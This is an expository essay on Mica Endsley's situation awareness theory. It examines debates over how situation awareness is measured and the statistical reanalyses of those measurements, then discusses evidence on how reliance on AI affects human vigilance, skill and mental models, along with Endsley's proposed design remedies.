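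Endsley answered her critics in several papers, chiefly *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings* (2015). She pointed out that her theory does specify how attention, working memory, mental models, goals and other factors affect what a person knows. She also argued that researchers can measure SA separately from performance. With SAGAT, they freeze a simulation to record what the pilot knows and only later find out whether the mission succeeds, so they don't have to infer one from the other.

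This answers the circularity charge in principle, because enough pilots who scored badly and won, or scored well and lost, would count against the theory. The answer works in practice only if SAGAT measures situation awareness and its scores are related to performance.

### How well the measurement reply holds up

Moens and colleagues consider SAGAT the best-supported of the 38 SA measures they found. They rely heavily on two of Endsley's own reviews. In the first, from 2020, she compared objective tests with people's ratings of their own SA and found that the two mostly did not agree. She thinks this is because self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. People who have just succeeded may also rate their SA too highly, which would bring back the circularity that critics complained about.

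In her 2021 review, Endsley compared SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which people answer questions while the task continues and the displays remain visible. She counted how often each test detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, while SPAM did so in 64% of its studies. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT's freezes harmed performance or increased workload, whereas 6 of 15 found that SPAM did.

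That doesn't settle whether a freeze changes SA itself. Sarter and Woods argued that the questions may prompt people to recall things they weren't thinking about, or suggest what is important. If a researcher asks a driver about coolant, the driver will probably watch the gauge more closely afterwards, even if she drives no better.

Endsley's evidence that SA predicts performance has a more serious problem. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, examined the same 2021 review, which had appeared online in 2019. They found that Endsley gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations between SA and performance was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not. She then averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations. She reasoned that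 not every aspect of SA is relevant to every measure of performance, but in effect she used the correlations themselves to decide which aspects were relevant.

Their calculation shows how easily a paper could earn full marks. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. With a true correlation of 0.29, a single test on 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three does so is

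1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Averaging only the results that pass also inflates the estimated effect. With 24 participants, a correlation below about 0.27 can't pass even the looser threshold, so if the true correlation were 0.1, the measured one would either be left out of the average or enter it as about 0.27 or more.

Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers using all 241 reported correlations, about half of which Endsley's method would have left out. A later systematic review (Bakdash et al., 2021) found an even weaker link between situation awareness (SA) and performance. The last column below shows the squared correlation, which is the share of variation in performance that goes with variation in SA.

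| Analysis | Correlations included | Average correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley's method | Significant or nearly significant only | 0.46 | 21% |
| Bakdash and colleagues | All 241 reported in 38 papers | 0.29 | 8% |
| Bakdash | 678 from 77 papers | 0.26 | 7% |

The lower estimates are preferable, but even they may be too high. Bakdash and colleagues found 139 further results that researchers had tested but not reported in detail, often because they were not significant. In the larger analysis, individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings SA may barely predict performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, again found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance.

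The counting method also casts doubt on the 85.5% and 94% figures, since Bakdash and colleagues report that Endsley calculated them using a similar rule. Proper use of SAGAT means analysing each level or question separately, which gives more chances of a positive result. Even if two displays were equally good, testing ten independent questions at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false difference 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). The percentages are therefore not a reliable measure of SAGAT's sensitivity, though it may well be sensitive.

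Moens and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's reviews. They are somewhat reassured that many different researchers carried out the more than 200 studies behind those reviews. In sport, the field of Endsley's Wayne Gretzky example, another review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much.

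There is little evidence on reliability, meaning whether a test gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a review of 15 instruments, found too little high-quality evidence to recommend any of them. It could not pool five studies of SAGAT because each had used different questions, a result of fitting the questions to the task. Fitting them this way may also partly explain the low consistency, since a nurse can know a patient's blood pressure without knowing when the next drug is due.

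Unreliable tests also make real relationships look weaker. If half the variation in SAGAT scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as about 0.26. Endsley can also point out that good SA helps only people who have the skill and time to act on it, as her 1990 study of combat pilots suggested. Both explanations for a weak link are reasonable, but researchers could use them to excuse almost any result unless they say in advance how strong the link should be and for whom. They could test the second explanation by predicting a stronger correlation among skilled pilots than among unskilled ones and then reporting every result.

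If SA scores were only another name for performance, the two would correlate strongly. They correlate weakly, so Endsley's reply about measurement holds against the charge of circularity, at least in simulators. But the weak correlation also undercuts the claim that SA strongly predicts how well people do.

It gives much less protection to accident investigators, who can't freeze the flight to question the crew. Cockpit recordings or a surviving pilot's account, if available, can reveal what the crew believed. Without such evidence, the charge of circularity still stands. Dekker warned in 2015 that people can accuse a crew of losing SA simply to blame them.

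## What happens to expertise when AI takes over the task?

Suppose the driver from the mountain pass buys a car whose AI monitors the engine and slows the car when the engine runs hot. She stops checking the gauge, so she no longer knows the engine's temperature. After a few years she may also have forgotten what a long climb does to an engine, and her son, who learned to drive in this car, may never have found out. Neither of them knows how the AI determines when to slow the car.

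Endsley's account predicts all four losses, though she has stated only some of them herself.

| What people lose | Endsley's own claim or an inference? |
|---|---|
| A current picture of the task they are monitoring | Her own claim, which she has tested since the 1990s |
| An expert's mental model, through lack of practice | She says that skills decay; that the mental model decays is an inference |
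| A beginner's chance to build a mental model | She wants training to protect the development of skills; the mechanism is an inference |
| An accurate mental model of the AI | Her own claim |

The losses require different remedies. An expert who has lost track of the situation can catch up if she has time and a good display, but someone without a mental model may not know what the same display means.

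### Losing track of the situation

People who monitor automation are less able to notice when it fails, understand the failure and take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of AI that gives advice based on stored rules. They compared five arrangements: people did the task by hand, the system advised them, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they vetoed it, or it did everything. Then the system failed and people had to decide for themselves.

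Low situation awareness (SA) was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less SA. People still perceived the basic facts but comprehended less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a computer choose a route don't have to combine the facts as they would to choose one themselves.

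The experiment couldn't show deskilling, because nobody loses an established skill in one laboratory session. It also measured a delay, which matters much more in a cockpit than in an office.

The effect depends on which part of a task the machine takes over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, had 30 people run a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. Automation helped most when it carried out actions, as long as it worked, but people who had given up that part recovered worse after a failure. When the computer chose among the options, people had less work and higher situation awareness, perhaps because they had more attention left for the situation.

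Endsley later chaired the National Academies committee that wrote *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The committee concluded that people have better situation awareness when they share a task with a machine than when the task is fully automated, but generally not enough to solve the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) described the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. Her 2018 presentation *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* gives figures for self-driving cars tested in California. Google's cars (later Waymo's) went 1,244 miles between disengagements (when the automation stops driving) in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. At those rates, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would go from taking over every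 five or six weeks to about twice a year.

That doesn't mean that greater reliability makes the whole system less safe. With invented numbers, suppose one AI fails once in 100 tasks and its operator catches 90% of the failures, while a better AI fails once in 1,000 tasks and its less attentive operator catches only 20%. The rates of uncaught failures are

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010 and 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008

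The better AI is still slightly safer, but a tenfold improvement has reduced uncaught failures by only a fifth. The result would be worse if the remaining failures were also the most serious.

### What Endsley says about skill

Endsley has long treated loss of skill as separate from loss of situation awareness. Her 1995 paper with Kiris mentions a "possible loss of skills", and her slides from 2000 list the two separately. The 2017 conundrum concerns awareness and the ability to take over, both of which an operator could lose while still knowing how to do the job.

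Endsley (2023) writes in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* that automation leads to "skill atrophy", and she counts deskilling among the fundamental problems that AI inherits from older automation. She argues that people who can't perform a complex cognitive task will struggle to notice when AI does it badly or to take over from it. But she says there has been relatively little research on how AI affects the development and maintenance of skills. The National Academies committee also listed skill retention as needing more study.

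In October 2023, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, published a policy statement on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, that people might mistake for Endsley's. It cites her work, and several of its sentences on bias match her *Ironies* paper almost word for word. However, it names no individual author, and the society's Executive Council takes such positions. The statement mentions loss of skills only in passing, as one of several challenges.

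The argument that mental models decay rests on Endsley's account of learning, in which people learn by correcting their wrong predictions. If the AI manages every climb, the driver makes no predictions and gets no corrections. She would probably forget rare exceptions, such as the smell of leaking coolant, before she forgot that climbs heat engines. Those exceptions are also what she would most need to know if the AI failed.

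The psychologist James Reason, quoted in Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013), similarly argued that operators get little practice at manual control when a system rarely fails. The blog goes further and argues that such operators never get beyond novice level.

### Evidence from people who use AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

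The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but the study was observational and other things changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Deskilling could explain this if AI made up for only part of the lost skill, but so could a heavier workload or a change in the patients.

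The researchers measured detection and did not test SA or mental models. Three months seems too short for a specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like. If AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors had more likely begun searching less carefully, which would be a failure of perception.

Researchers have run randomised trials with beginners. In one, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with access to an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they check an AI's work. The quiz comes closer than the colonoscopy study to measuring a mental model, because it tested whether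 people understood how the library worked. But they took it straight after the task, so it doesn't show how long the difference lasts.

The effect on learning also depends on the kind of help AI gives. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two versions of an AI tutor on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and had no significant effect on exam scores.

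In their 2026 trials, Dubey and colleagues reportedly also found no impairment among people who used AI only for hints. If those people chose how to use it, they may simply have been more determined to learn. Bastani's trial avoids that problem because the researchers decided which version each class received.

These results fit Endsley's theory of learning. A student who gets a hint still has to attempt an answer and can find out it was wrong, while a student who copies a solution can skip both steps. But other theories of learning would predict the same results, and none of these studies tested whether people could project what would happen next.

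### Understanding the AI

People who supervise AI need a mental model of the AI as well as of the task. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, conventional automation activated in error and pushed the aircraft's nose down. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, an article based on an interview with Endsley, the pilots had not been adequately trained to turn it off.

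Endsley thinks AI makes this harder. Her title *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* refers to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human's job more difficult and more important. Endsley adds five ironies:

- AI is still not that intelligent.
- The more intelligent and adaptive AI is, the less people can understand it.
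- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases and to know when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

Systems built by machine learning have no readable list of rules, so users have to guess at their limits from experience. An update can make a correct guess wrong, so users in effect have to relearn the system every few months without seeing how it works inside.

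The irony about compensating builds on Endsley's finding that pilots with poor SA can still do well if they realise it and fly cautiously. Automation makes it harder for people to notice that their SA is poor. Nordhoff and colleagues, whom she cites, asked Tesla drivers about Autopilot: 46% believed it improved their SA, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Endsley suggests that both can be true, since drivers are freer to look around at some moments and pay less attention at others.

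Advice from an AI also changes how people look for evidence. They tend to start from its recommendation and seek information for or against it, so they may repeat its mistake instead of catching it. Fluent language makes this worse by removing cues people normally use to judge reliability, such as the source of a claim or signs that the data conflict.

### Does the argument depend on AI being weak?

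Endsley used ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 to support her first irony. She wrote that it could only rephrase information and predict likely words, and that machine learning performed poorly in novel situations. She repeated in the Norwegian interview that AI only recognises statistical patterns.

That description is out of date. By late 2026, AI systems can carry out long software projects with little help, and they have produced new results in mathematics. They still make mistakes, sometimes on tasks a skilled person could finish in a few hours.

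The deskilling argument applies even if AI is intelligent. People lose practice because AI does the task well enough for them to stop doing it, so more capable AI should make the problem worse. But the loss of skill matters for safety only if people still have to check the work or take over, and if a skilled person could catch some of the remaining errors. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi with no steering wheel doesn't need to stay good at driving.

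Requiring a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis doesn't protect patients if she can't tell which ones are wrong. HFES would let AI operate alone if tests showed it to be at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people, including in hazardous conditions. When a system meets that standard, safety is a much weaker reason to preserve the old skill.

### Do skills shift instead of disappearing?

Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes* (2026) sees deskilling by AI as a real risk, but recalls similar warnings in the 1970s that handheld calculators would damage the skills of every later generation. One counterargument is that people gave up long division and used the time for harder problems, and that workers will likewise trade their old skills for the skill of directing AI. Shiri Melumad, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, takes a related view in Wharton Human-AI Research's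 *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026). She is more concerned about passive use than about the technology itself.

The reply is right about skills that people no longer need, but it applies less well to checking AI, because checking draws on much of the same knowledge as doing the task. Someone who uses a calculator doesn't need to be quick at long division, but to spot a misplaced decimal point she needs to know roughly how large the answer should be. Similarly, a pilot might become clumsier at the controls and still understand what the aircraft is about to do.

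The reply depends on whether people can keep a good mental model without doing the work. Endsley's theory allows for this if they keep making predictions and seeing the results. Researchers could test it by giving work with planted errors to long-term AI users and to people who still do the task themselves, then comparing how many errors each group catches. The colonoscopy study can't answer the question because it measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they corrected it.

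### Endsley's remedies

Endsley wants AI to show people, while they work, what it detects, how it interprets that information, what it predicts will happen and how well it can handle the situation. The first three correspond to the three levels of SA. She cites two reviews, by van de Merwe and colleagues and by Wickens and colleagues, which found that this kind of transparency improved SA and reduced out-of-the-loop problems. It is the best-supported of her remedies, but the National Academies committee points out that it helps only once a person is paying attention to the AI.

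Endsley is more cautious about general explanations of how an AI works. Operators often have no time to read them, and she cites Druce and colleagues, who found that people form highly inaccurate mental models of AI that are hard to correct.

Design can also keep people involved. Endsley wants them to have meaningful roles that preserve their expertise, and the committee describes research on periodically returning a task to manual control. Studies have found that this reduces workload and improves engagement. The committee cites only one paper on skill retention, a conference paper by Volz and colleagues (2016). The idea fits Endsley's theory well, since the driver would again have to watch the gauge and predict the temperature, but it needs testing over months or years.

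Endsley recommends that people learn to do the task themselves as well as to work with the AI, and that they retrain when the AI changes. The National Academies committee adds that teams should practise with AI that is sometimes wrong. It based this on research into human teams, in which trainers disrupted a task so that the team had to adapt. The committee called for studies of whether such methods work with AI.

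Endsley also wants developers to test people and AI together before using a system where safety is at stake, and to measure users' SA and trust as well as the system's accuracy. HFES asks for proof that operators can notice a failure and take over in time, even when distracted. Such tests would reveal an out-of-the-loop problem but could easily miss deskilling, because most people who test a new system learned the job without it and still have the mental models that later users may lack. Developers would need to repeat the tests after several years, with experts who have relied on the system throughout and newcomers who have never worked without it.
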